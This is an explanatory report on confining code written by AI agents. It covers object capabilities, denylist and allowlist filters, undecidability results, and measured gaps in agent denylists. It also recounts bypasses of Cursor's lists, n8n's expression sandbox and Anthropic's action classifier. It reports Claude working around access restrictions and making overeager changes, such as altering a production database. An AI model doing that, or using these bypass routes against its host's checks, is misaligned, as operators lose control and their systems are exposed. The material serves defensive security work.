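# Object capabilities and pattern filters as ways to confine code written by AI agents

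## What agent-written code can reach, and what confinement means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents act by writing programs or shell commands (lines of text that instruct the operating system). The program or machine that runs this code is called the host. It needs protection from the code, which usually runs before any person has read it. Two approaches to this problem are older than AI agents. A pattern filter accepts or rejects code based on its text or structure before it runs. Under the object-capability approach, code runs with no powers except the objects the host has given it.

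### How text becomes action

A language model produces only text. OpenAI says of the shell tool it offers developers that "a model can only propose shell commands", so a separate program has to run them. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, its coding agent. The model either answers the user or requests an action, such as listing the files in a directory. The agent software performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers the user.

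In the simplest design, each request is a tool call, which names one function and its arguments. As Varda and Pai describe in *Code Mode*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the model emits a special marker, a short structured message in the JSON data format and a closing marker. The surrounding software pauses the model, parses the message, calls the tool and feeds the result back in. Every result passes through the model, even when the model only copies it into the next call. They propose giving the model a single tool that runs a program, which calls all the other tools as ordinary functions. Whatever the program prints goes back to the model.

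*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task, computing summary statistics for a table of several gigabytes. The agent first finds a tool that can read the file. It then writes one program to load the table, filter the rows and compute the statistics. It runs the program in a separate environment and checks the result against the request. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and writes a revised version, up to a fixed number of attempts.

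### Why developers let agents write programs

The main reason for agents to write code instead of making tool calls is cost, since developers pay for each token, or unit of text, that a model processes. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems.) With tool calls, the transcript of a two-hour meeting passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. With code, the transcript moves between the two services without entering the model's context, and the model loads only the tool descriptions it needs. Anthropic says token use in its example falls from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7%. Programs also handle loops, conditions and errors in one step, while tool calls need a new query to the model at each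 turn.

Controlled comparisons mostly support this. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran three open-weight models on 119 office-style tasks under a plan fixed in advance. Writing code cut token use by 70 to 90%. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, while the third model's gain of 2.5 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models on 309 function-calling problems, and 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON calls. Three earlier OpenAI models did worse by 20 to 27 points because they wrote line breaks in a form that made their scripts fail. Patel and colleagues also report that JSON calls are still the dominant interface in deployed systems, and Cloudflare labels its code-writing package experimental. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code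 Help?* (2026) reports that the large savings Anthropic and Cloudflare advertise come from calls to external services, and that neither company reported results on a coding benchmark.

Code also lets an agent do things that no tool designer provided for. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares robot agents running GPT-6 Astra and reports 96 task instances that only the agent writing code solved and 36 that only the agent making tool calls solved. In some of the 96, the code used the robot's camera data to compute a quantity that no tool returns.

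The same freedom makes code harder to contain. A tool call can only name a listed function, whereas a program can combine everything within its reach. Felendler and colleagues found that code execution greatly reduced token use and time, but they also identified sixteen classes of attack that it introduces or makes worse. Anthropic warns that running agent-written code requires a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted programs), resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls do not need. The performance studies needed little of this protection. Rai ran the programs in a subprocess with resource limits but no container, and Patel and colleagues used an ordinary shell subprocess. Both used simulated tools, so little could go wrong.

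### Mistakes, injected instructions and workarounds

Agent-written code can cause harm through mistakes, prompt injection, or a model that itself works against the host's defences. These causes differ in how hard anyone is trying to get past those defences.

A model might mistakenly write code that deletes the wrong directory. Such code is dangerous but isn't written to evade defences, so even a crude check that catches common destructive commands will prevent some accidents.

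Prompt injection adds an adversary, who plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to redirect the agent without communicating with the model directly. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent incorporates into its actions. Code execution creates more ways for injected text to influence the agent, because the outputs and error messages of one program shape the next program it writes. The attacker may know the host's defences well, but depends on the model to follow the planted instructions.

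The remaining case requires no outside interference. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes instances in which its model Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping, for example to reach data behind a token or a fee, or to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. A model only has to keep pursuing its task after it should have stopped; it needs no hostile aim. This case is also the hardest to defend against, because the retry loop that helps a model fix its bugs also lets it try one route after another and learn from each error message.

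### Authority and the trusted base

A program can do no more damage than its authority allows. Authority means the effects that code can cause, directly or through the objects it can reach, so it is broader than a list of permissions. For example, a program that cannot open a network connection can still send data out if it can call a function that sends email. Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent might read a secret in one step and send it away in a later one, although the rules allow each step by itself. Code may get its authority from capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use. Ordinary programs get most of theirs as ambient authority, which they have merely because of where they run.

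Limits on authority depend on the software that enforces them. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the confinement to hold, such as the language engine, the compiler and the kernel (the core of the operating system). "Trusted" here means depended on, so even a badly written kernel belongs to the trusted base if its failure would let the program out. Odersky and colleagues trust a compiler, a library, the runtime that executes checked programs and, optionally, a local model that handles secret material. They do not trust the cloud-hosted model that drives the agent, the code it submits or any content from outside, and they assume that the cloud model may be cooperating fully with an attacker. A defence that holds under that assumption also covers mistakes and injected instructions.

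Isolation always depends on trusting some components, and the form of isolation determines which ones. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, programs in a lightweight sandbox share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let them escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, but its security depends on the software that emulates the machine.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson named the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a program, the customer, that calls a possibly untrustworthy program, the service, and gives it data to work on. The problem is to run the service so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson required that no confined program be able to leak, but not that every program still work when confined. He singled out leaks because a service that copies confidential data to its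 owner generally leaves the customer no evidence, unlike one that computes a wrong answer.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the kind of channel they use:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file. File locks also qualify. If the system stops one program from opening a file while another has it open, the service can signal a bit by holding the file open or closing it.
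- Legitimate channels carry information that has to leave, such as the bill for the service. A dishonest service can encode the customer's data in the amount.
- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". A service can vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program can observe the effect on the speed of the machine. The signal is noisy, but a suitable encoding gets the message through reliably, however small the effect, so long as it is not zero.

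Lampson judged total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. He instead proposed that a confined program may call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts not to leak. The confined program must also keep no memory from one call to the next. The caller must determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce that choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information leaks.

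A trusted base with no bugs can still leak information through timing. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that works correctly.

In an agent system, the host's operator is the customer and the agent-written program is the service. After a prompt injection, the attacker who planted the text takes the place of the service's owner. The program can have many legitimate channels. Anthropic's guide warns, for example, that an agent can send data to any web domain the operator has allowed. The rule against keeping memory between runs fits agents poorly, because many of them save files and reusable functions. Varda and Pai's design comes closer to following it by running each program in a new isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine's memory, and then discarding the isolate. However, the printed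 output returns to the model, which can write it into the next program.

Agent operators worry about more than secrecy, since a program can delete a database without leaking anything. Confining agent code therefore means keeping both its effects and its communications within limits the operator chooses. Lampson could treat unauthorized access as a problem with known solutions, but in an ordinary JavaScript program, the language provides almost no protection against it.

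### Objects, prototypes and the global object

JavaScript is the main language of web pages and also runs on servers. Apart from simple values such as numbers and text, every value is an object, a collection of named properties. Functions are objects too. A variable holds a reference to an object rather than the object itself, so two variables can refer to the same object, and a change made through one is visible through the other. Passing an object to a function gives the function a reference to the object and therefore the ability to use it.

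Objects inherit properties from other objects, called their prototypes. When a program reads a property that an object lacks, the engine looks in the object's prototype, then in that prototype's prototype, and so on up the chain. All ordinary arrays share one prototype, which supplies methods such as `map` for transforming each element. If a program replaces `map` on that prototype, the change affects every array that inherits from that prototype, including arrays in other authors' code.

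`Array`, `Object`, `Function` and their prototypes are intrinsics, meaning objects built into the language. The global object makes many of them available by name to all code. The host environment adds other names, such as `console` for printing and `fetch` for network requests. Code can also reach some intrinsics without naming them. For example, writing `[1, 2]` creates an array that inherits from the shared array prototype.

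A running JavaScript program can also generate new code. The built-in function `eval` executes text as code, and `Function` turns text into a new function. The program can assemble that text while it runs, from parts that look unremarkable in the source.

### What five harmless lines can reach

The following program adds three prices and prints the result.

```js
const prices = [12, 8, 5];
let total = 0;
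for (const price of prices) total += price;
const report = { items: prices.length, total: total };
console.log(report);
```

Suppose a host runs the program unconfined in Node.js, the most common environment for JavaScript outside the browser. The program can then reach all of the following.

| Within reach | Route | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Its own array, numbers and report | Its variables | Compute the total |
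| Intrinsics and shared prototypes | Inheritance and global names | Change how arrays and objects behave for other code in the same environment |
| `eval` and `Function` | Global object | Run code that is absent from the source text |
| Printed output | `console` | Pass text to the model or to a log |
| Clocks, timers and random numbers | Global object | Measure time, delay work, signal through timing |
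| The running process and its settings | `process`, a global name in Node.js | Read passwords and keys stored in the settings, or stop the process |
| The network | `fetch` and the module loader | Contact any address that the machine can reach, including internal services |
| Files | Module loader, which brings in Node.js's libraries | Read, alter or delete whatever the user's account can |
| Other programs on the machine | Module loader | Start them with the same user's rights |
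| Processor time and memory | Running at all | Slow down or exhaust the machine |

Even read-only access to files can expose credentials. Anthropic's guide lists common files that contain them, including configuration files with database passwords, saved logins for code repositories and cloud services, and private keys. If the host runs the program inside its own process, the shared prototypes may include ones that the host's own code depends on.

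The program needs only its own values, the ordinary behaviour of arrays and objects, and a way to print. `console` is the only power added by the host environment that appears in its source text. The program can also reach the files, the network and the other programs on the machine, although none of these appears in its five lines.

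## Pattern filters, and whether a denylist can be complete

A pattern filter judges a program by its text, or by a structure built from the text, but the text may name only a few of the things the program can reach. A filter is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the host's rules, even if it rejects many harmless ones. A denylist is sound only if it is complete, meaning that every program that would cause the forbidden effect matches some entry.

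### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filters compare the text of a program or command with a set of patterns. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, controls shell commands this way. In an example from Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, one rule allows `git commit` and another denies every command beginning with `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared code repository. Deny rules take precedence over rules that make the agent ask the user, and both take precedence over allow rules. Before comparing a command with the patterns, Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and requires an allow rule to match each part separately. It also removes certain wrappers, such as a command that puts a time limit on another command. But Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", because there are many ways to write the same request.

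A syntax-tree denylist parses the program and searches the resulting tree for forbidden constructs. Parsing removes differences in spacing and layout and distinguishes a call to `eval` from the word "eval" in a comment. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes such a filter for control programs that language models write in Python. The filter runs 29 checks in eight categories without executing the program. Six are security checks that look for imports, file access, functions that execute text as code, and special attributes that expose Python's internals. Most of the others look for bugs, such as unguarded divisions and missing return values.

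A syntax tree contains only what is written in the source code. If a program computes a property name at run time, the tree contains the expression but not the resulting name. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports a similar limit in a scanner for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. The scanner recognises a well-known path to a credentials file, but it may miss secrets whose path is uninformative or generated at run time.

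An allowlist filter instead accepts a program only if every construct in it belongs to a permitted subset of the language. The five-line program that adds up prices needs numbers, arrays, variables, addition, a loop over an array, an object with two named properties, the property `length` and the function `console.log`. A filter could accept only these constructs and require the program to declare every other name it uses. It would then reject any program that refers to `process`, `fetch` or `eval`, even if the filter's author never listed those names. It would also reject a harmless program that computes a square root, until somebody extended the subset. ADsafe, a filter for advertisements on web pages, allowed only a subset of JavaScript, and the compiler that Odersky and colleagues trust accepts only a safe subset of Scala.

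A filter can also rewrite the program, replacing each operation whose effect can't be determined from the source with a call to a checking function. For example, when the program tries to read a property whose name it has computed, the checking function receives the actual name and stops the program if the name is forbidden. This works only if the filter finds every such operation, the program cannot tamper with the checking function, and the function applies an adequate rule, which may be a denylist or an allowlist. The workflow tool n8n has combined inserted checks with a syntax-tree filter.

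### The argument against denylists

The case against using a denylist to contain hostile code rests on five premises:

1. The harm a program causes lies in what it does.
2. A filter examines only the program's form.
3. Many forms produce the same effect.
4. A denylist admits whatever it does not list.
5. An adversary may know the list.

Together they imply that an adversary can search for an unlisted form of the forbidden action, and that the filter will let it through.

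The claim that harm lies in effects is sound, but if anything it understates the difficulty. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, define an operation as a change in the state of the host, so two commands that leave the same result perform the same operation, however differently they work. But the same result can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning lines of development in a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Nothing in the deletion command shows which the user intended. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports a related limit in auditing the software that runs agents. Rule-based analysis caught flaws with a recurring code shape, such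 as a missing check on a file path, but was less effective on flaws that depended on who owned a resource, which strings were secret or whether a hand-made list was complete.

Text matching and syntax-tree denylists examine only the form of code. Claude Code's rules against reading a file, for instance, apply to its built-in file tools and to shell commands that it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends an operating-system sandbox to block all processes from the file. Rewriting the code is a partial exception, because the inserted checks examine real values while the program runs. Another partial exception is a reviewer that tries to work out what the code will do. Anthropic uses a language model as a classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, and instructs it to judge an action's real-world impact and not just its surface text. If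 an agent writes a script that assembles a command, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the assembled command. But it still has to predict the effect from text, and its predictions can be wrong.

Many different commands can produce the same effect, and a denylist has trouble blocking them all when they share no feature that a rule could match. Programs that can print a file's contents, for example, may have different names and main purposes and share only that effect. A large number of commands does not defeat a filter by itself, because a single rule with a wildcard matches infinitely many. Software can also convert variants to a standard form before it applies the rules, as Claude Code does when it replaces PowerShell aliases with the full command names.

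A denylist on its own allows everything it doesn't list, but agents often combine several lists. Chen and Lin describe an arrangement in which a denylist blocks some commands, an allowlist lets others run, and the rest go to the user or a model for approval. How much of the rest gets through depends on the reviewer. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that constant prompting leads people to stop paying close attention. Chen and Lin infer that asking the user has largely become equivalent to allowing the command. The 93% figure does not prove this, since most requests may deserve approval, but it does mean that a dangerous request arrives among many that the user is used to accepting.

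An adversary can often read the denylist, because projects store it in the same repository as their source code. Hiding it would help only for a while, because a model can learn what is on the list by seeing which of its attempts are blocked.

The argument therefore applies to an adversary, and to a model that keeps trying, if the denylist has a gap, but it does not prove that every denylist must have one. On a machine with a fixed set of commands, someone could in principle find and block every command that performs a given operation. This is harder for programs in a general-purpose language, because there are infinitely many possible programs to check.

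### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting a file. It states that no algorithm can check every program for such a property and always stop with the right answer.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this kind of reasoning to a gatekeeper that examines programs written by an AI assistant. For any computation, one can build a program that first runs the computation internally and then performs a forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper that classified all such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

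One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true, so certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture. The program passed every test run, at lengths from ten to a million steps.

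Violations and safe programs differ in what evidence can establish. Let B(*p*, *t*) mean that program *p* performs the forbidden action within *t* steps. Then

- *p* breaks the rule if B(*p*, *t*) is true for some *t*;
- *p* obeys the rule if B(*p*, *t*) is false for every *t*.

A single value of *t* is enough to prove a violation, because anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Running a safe program never proves it safe, because the next step might be the forbidden one. Pérez-Acle shows that a procedure can eventually confirm every violation, but that no procedure can confirm all the safe programs without also accepting an unsafe one. In this sense an exact denylist exists for a simple prohibition, but it is useless as a gate. When the program is safe, the search never ends, and the gatekeeper cannot know whether to keep waiting.

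Secrecy is harder still. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it holds. Suppose one run has published three values and the other only two so far. The second run may have stopped, in which case the program leaks, or it may just be slow. No procedure can confirm every leak or every program that keeps the secret. This version of the rule doesn't cover timing, so it leaves out Lampson's covert channels.

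Real computers have limited time, and a time limit makes these questions decidable because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit and observe what it does. But Pérez-Acle also proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs, so checking can take about as long as running. These are worst-case results. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical but adversarial. That is reassuring about accidents, but an opponent could still choose a program that is hard to check.

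Rice's theorem rules out an exact check of behaviour, but a cautious check can still reject every unsafe program if it also rejects some safe ones. For example, a filter that rejects everything is sound. Pérez-Acle therefore requires only a checkable set that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse, which is easier than judging every program correctly. Programs that are acceptable but not required can fall inside or outside the set.

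### Why an allowlisted subset can be sound

An allowlisted subset is a cautious check of this kind. If no permitted construct, alone or in combination with others, can cause the forbidden effect, then no program in the subset can cause it. The filter only has to confirm that a program stays within the subset, which a parser can do in finite time, without predicting what the program will do.

A denylist could in principle define the same boundary as an allowlist, since any fixed set of accepted programs can be defined by what it excludes. The problem with a denylist is that it accepts anything it doesn't list, not that it inspects syntax. If an entry is missing, the denylist lets a harmful program through and nobody may notice, whereas an allowlist with a missing entry rejects a harmless program and the user complains.

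How many ordinary programs a sound check must reject depends on the language. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) wanted to guarantee that the steps of an automated workflow have no outside effects of their own. The steps ran on the BEAM, the virtual machine for Erlang and Elixir. Programs there can construct names and load new code while they run, so a sound check would have to reject most ordinary programs. A check that only searched for known dangerous calls would accept ordinary programs but miss dangerous calls made indirectly.

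McCann instead compiles each step to a restricted form of WebAssembly, a portable low-level code format. A WebAssembly module must declare every outside function it calls. Before a step runs, a gate checks the declared functions against a list of functions that have no outside effects, and rejects the module if it declares any others. A step that needs a web page returns a description of the request, and a separate interpreter decides whether to carry it out. The check took about 40 microseconds on the four steps McCann tested.

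The gate checks only the module's form, but this still limits what the module can do, because the WebAssembly runtime provides no way to call an undeclared function. The guarantee depends on the trusted base, which includes the runtime. As with any allowlist, it also depends on the listed functions being as harmless as their author believed.

### How incomplete denylists are in practice

Chen and Lin measured how often the denylists that people write for agents have gaps. They call an operation *incompletely blocked* by a denylist on a given host if two conditions hold:

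- the list blocks at least one command that performs the operation;
- at least one other command on the host performs the same operation and gets past the list.

The first condition excludes operations that the list's author ignored, perhaps on purpose. For example, a list that never mentions deletion does not count as a failed attempt to prevent it. The definition also applies to a particular host, so a complete list can become incomplete when somebody installs another program there.

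Chen and Lin collected their lists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The sample size is 1,709 denylists in the abstract and 1,731 in one passage, both with 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. The breakdown by agent adds up to 1,709: 1,000 lists for Claude Code (chosen at random from more than 24,000 projects), 136 for Codex and 573 for OpenCode. Chen and Lin examined seven file operations on a standard installation of Debian Linux. They counted a command as a gap only after running it in a sandbox and observing the effect.

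For each of the seven operations, Chen and Lin calculated what share of the denylists that tried to block it were fragile, meaning that they left another way to do it. The rates ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%.

The problem was common regardless of a project's popularity or which agent it used. Every rate was at least 44% in each popularity group and at least 46% for each agent. The most popular projects, those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 of them, so this is weak evidence that more popular projects write better lists.

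A professionally maintained denylist can also be incomplete. Turning on Claude Code's auto mode suspends any allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code without review. Claude Code identifies these rules from a list, and Anthropic says that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found a gap in the list and reported it to Anthropic.

Chen and Lin found statistical support for two reasons that commands get past denylists. The first is that the people writing the lists don't know about some commands. Less widely used commands were more likely to get past a list, although popularity made almost no difference for deletion. The second is that they may leave a versatile command off the list so that it can still be used legitimately. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform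 only one.

The evidence for versatility is weaker than it looks, because a command that performs more operations belongs on more lists and so has more chances to be left off one. Nobody asked the people who wrote the lists why they left commands out. A third hypothesis was that they overlook commands whose dangerous ability is hidden behind another purpose. Chen and Lin rejected it because gaps were more common among commands whose short documentation mentions the operation than among those whose documentation doesn't (40.1% against 5.7%).

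They also counted how many commands an author would have to add to close the gaps they found.

| Operation | Fewest commands to add | Mean | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change a file's permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

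The mean of 217 applies only to reading files. Closing every gap in everything a list targets requires adding an average of 180 commands, and up to 603. This average can be lower than the one for reading because many lists do not try to prevent reading.

A simple calculation shows why such repairs tend to fail. Suppose that 217 routes to an effect must each be on the list, and that the author remembers each one independently with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them are on the list is

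0.99^217 ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

If the author remembers each route with a probability of 0.95, the chance of a complete list falls to about 0.0015%. An even chance would require a probability of about 0.997 for each route. Changing a file's permissions has a mean of three routes, so a probability of 0.99 gives a 97% chance of covering them all. Some denylists can therefore be complete, if what they block is narrow enough.

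The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, which is unlikely. An author who knows one obscure command may well know others, which would make a complete list more likely than calculated. But the probability of omission also varies from command to command, as the finding on ignorance indicates, and for a given average, this variation makes a complete list less likely. An author can also replace many entries with one broad rule, but the rule will also block legitimate work.

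The study probably understates the number of gaps, since the search for them was not exhaustive and did not cover network access. It may overstate the number of failures, because Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from what it blocks. If an author blocked the usual deletion command only to prevent accidents, the list is incomplete by Chen and Lin's definition but may still do what the author wanted.

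### Cursor's denylist and the allowlists that failed

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a feature called auto-run that executes the agent's commands without asking the user. Users could once list commands that the agent was not to run on its own. In July 2025, Information Security Buzz reported that researchers at the security firm Backslash had found four ways around the list. The list was reliable only if a command's text showed which program would run, no command contained another, and a forbidden command appeared on the command line and not in a file. The researchers concluded that every command on the list has infinitely many unlisted equivalents.

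According to the researchers, Cursor first replied that users could have prevented the problem by listing more commands, then confirmed that it would retire the denylist in version 1.3. Cursor's *Changelog* for that version lists "Improved security by removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run". The entry gives no further reason and does not mention Backslash.

Some command-line agents still support deny rules. Cursor's *Permissions*, the documentation for its command-line tool, describes deny rules that take precedence over allow rules. The command-line version of GitHub's Copilot agent works the same way.

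Command allowlists have failed too. *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Cursor versions before 1.3 that let an attacker run commands outside the allowlist. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, the same release in which it told users to rely on the allowlist. A few months later, the company's security documentation stated that Cursor did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible.

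NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* describes a second flaw, in which versions before 2.3 let certain commands built into the shell run without being on the user's allowlist. An attacker could use them to change settings that affect how the allowlisted commands behave. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* describes how an attacker could make early versions of Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation, and attributes this to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

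Some of these failures were bugs in recognising which command would run. Others arose because a command's effect depends not only on its name but also on its arguments, the files it reads and the settings it runs under. An allowlist is sound only if it rejects everything unlisted and everything listed has limited effects under all conditions. The functions on McCann's list were chosen because they have no outside effects, whereas a list of shell commands contains whole programs, many built to do several things. The versatile commands that were hard to handle in Chen and Lin's denylists are just as hard to handle in an allowlist.

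Cursor now relies less on lists. Under Auto-review, its recommended default since May 2026, calls on the allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a language model reviews the rest (Cursor, *Run Modes*). Cursor's *Agent Security* still calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary."

### What filters are good for

People who use denylists can reply that completeness is the wrong standard. A filter takes few resources to run, since it needs no virtual machine or second model, and Chen and Lin's results lend some support to the view that it prevents accidents. The gaps they found were mostly in less common commands, whereas a model's accidental mistakes will usually involve common ones, which people remember to put on a denylist. No source here measures what share of real accidents a denylist prevents.

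AI models have made the kind of mistake that filters are meant to catch. Anthropic's internal log of incidents in which Claude was overeager includes an attempt to change a production database. Even in the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code asks before running a command that would delete the whole file system or the user's home directory, a check Anthropic calls a "circuit breaker against model error". The syntax-tree filter in *From Language Models to Control Policies* caught programs in which a model, through error rather than hostility, had stored data on a function object between calls, which the filter's rules forbid.

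Some Cursor users missed having the denylist for this reason. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a thread on the company's forum, one user wanted high-risk commands such as deletion always to require permission. Another complained that the agent had deleted project files even though the command ran in a sandbox. Cursor's sandbox lets commands write to the project by default, so it doesn't prevent such deletions. Cursor has kept a separate protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically.

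A filter can also warn the host that something is wrong. A blocked command is evidence that the agent made a mistake, received injected instructions or is trying to get around a restriction, and the host can respond to repeated blocks. Claude Code's auto mode stops the model and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present. Those blocks come from a classifier, but a host could count a pattern filter's blocks in the same way.

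Alarms are useful only if most of them are justified, and reducing false alarms tends to let more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, and a pattern filter has no information about consent.

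Anthropic recommends using permission rules and an operating-system sandbox together. The rules stop the agent from attempting some actions, and the sandbox limits what a command can reach if it gets past the rules. If the denylist misses a harmful command, the operator gets no warning, and the damage depends on what the sandbox allows the command to reach.

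## What became of JavaScript sandboxes that filtered code

Websites ran JavaScript written by outsiders long before AI agents began to write it. Social networks wanted outside developers' applications in their pages, and publishers wanted advertisements that could respond to a reader's clicks. All the scripts that a page loads directly share one global object, so an unrestricted advertisement can read and change everything on the page. Several companies tried to prevent this by filtering the code.

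### FBJS, ADsafe and AngularJS

Facebook created FBJS, a restricted form of JavaScript, for applications that ran inside its pages. Facebook's servers rejected some constructs, renamed each application's variables so they could not refer to the page's variables, and inserted checks into operations whose target was known only at run time. Applications also received wrapped versions of the page's objects.

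Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly studied this combination in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers* (2009). They worked from a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct in a language does. They found ways around Facebook's checks, and the company then repaired the checks. They also proved isolation properties for a subset of JavaScript about as expressive as FBJS, protected by filtering, rewriting and wrapping together. The rewriting and the wrappers were sound only if the filter had already removed certain constructs. Facebook retired FBJS in 2012, and applications moved into frames, which the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page.

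Douglas Crockford developed ADsafe at Yahoo. Its filter accepted only advertisements written in a subset of JavaScript, and those advertisements could act on the page only through a library of approved functions. In *ADsafety*, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2011) tried to verify that library with a type system, a set of rules that can be checked without running the code. The attempt exposed several bugs. Once the bugs were fixed, they proved that an advertisement could neither load new code nor alter the page outside its own area. The proof assumes that every program the filter accepts also obeys the type system, and they supported this assumption with tests.

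AngularJS, Google's framework for building web pages, evaluated short expressions that developers wrote into page templates. These expressions already lacked loops and function definitions, but they could read properties and call functions, which let them follow references from one object to the next. Google therefore added a sandbox that checked for forbidden objects and properties. Researchers published escapes for one version after another, and Google patched them until it removed the sandbox in version 1.6, in 2016. According to Google's security guide, the sandbox "reduced the surface area of the vulnerability but never removed it", and developers kept relying on it for security.

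### The checks in n8n

n8n is a tool for automating work across several services, such as copying new orders from a shop into a spreadsheet. Users build workflows out of steps, and the settings of a step can contain expressions, which are snippets of JavaScript that n8n evaluates when the workflow runs. An expression might take the email address from an incoming record. n8n's *Release notes* describe an AI assistant that helps users build workflows, so a language model may write some of these expressions. In any case, whoever writes an expression has permission to edit workflows but should not gain control of the server. An AI agent whose code runs on a host is in the same position.

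Until August 2026, n8n's server by default evaluated expressions inside its own process and relied on checks to contain them. JFrog's *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* describes three layers:

- n8n prepared an environment in which most of the dangerous global objects were undefined or empty. For example, a stand-in for the object that represents the running process gave the platform and process number, but hid the process's settings unless the operator had chosen to expose them.
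- A text pattern searched the expression for one dangerous property.
- n8n parsed the expression and neutralised dangerous parts of the syntax tree before running it.

The syntax-tree layer did two main things, according to The Hacker News (2026). It redirected every name the expression had not defined to a data object n8n controlled, so that the name could not refer to anything in Node.js. It also checked the names of the properties the expression used. The redirection was meant to work like an allowlist, since an expression would find only what n8n had put in the data object. The text pattern and the property checks were denylists.

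### Eight flaws in nine months

The first flaw in the series became public on 19 December 2025. GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, attributes it to an execution context "not sufficiently isolated from the underlying runtime". n8n added safeguards on expressions but still ran them in the server's process. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

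Most of the flaws that researchers found over the following months came from operations that the filter missed. Arghire reports in *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise* that the firm Pillar Security notified n8n of an escape on 21 December. Two days later, n8n released a fix that blocked the form of expression Pillar had used. The next day, Pillar got past the fix by putting its code in a part of the expression that the filter did not check. Pillar blamed both failures on incomplete analysis of the syntax tree. It said that the filter relied on assumptions about how people write JavaScript, and that "we found ways to express the same operations differently".

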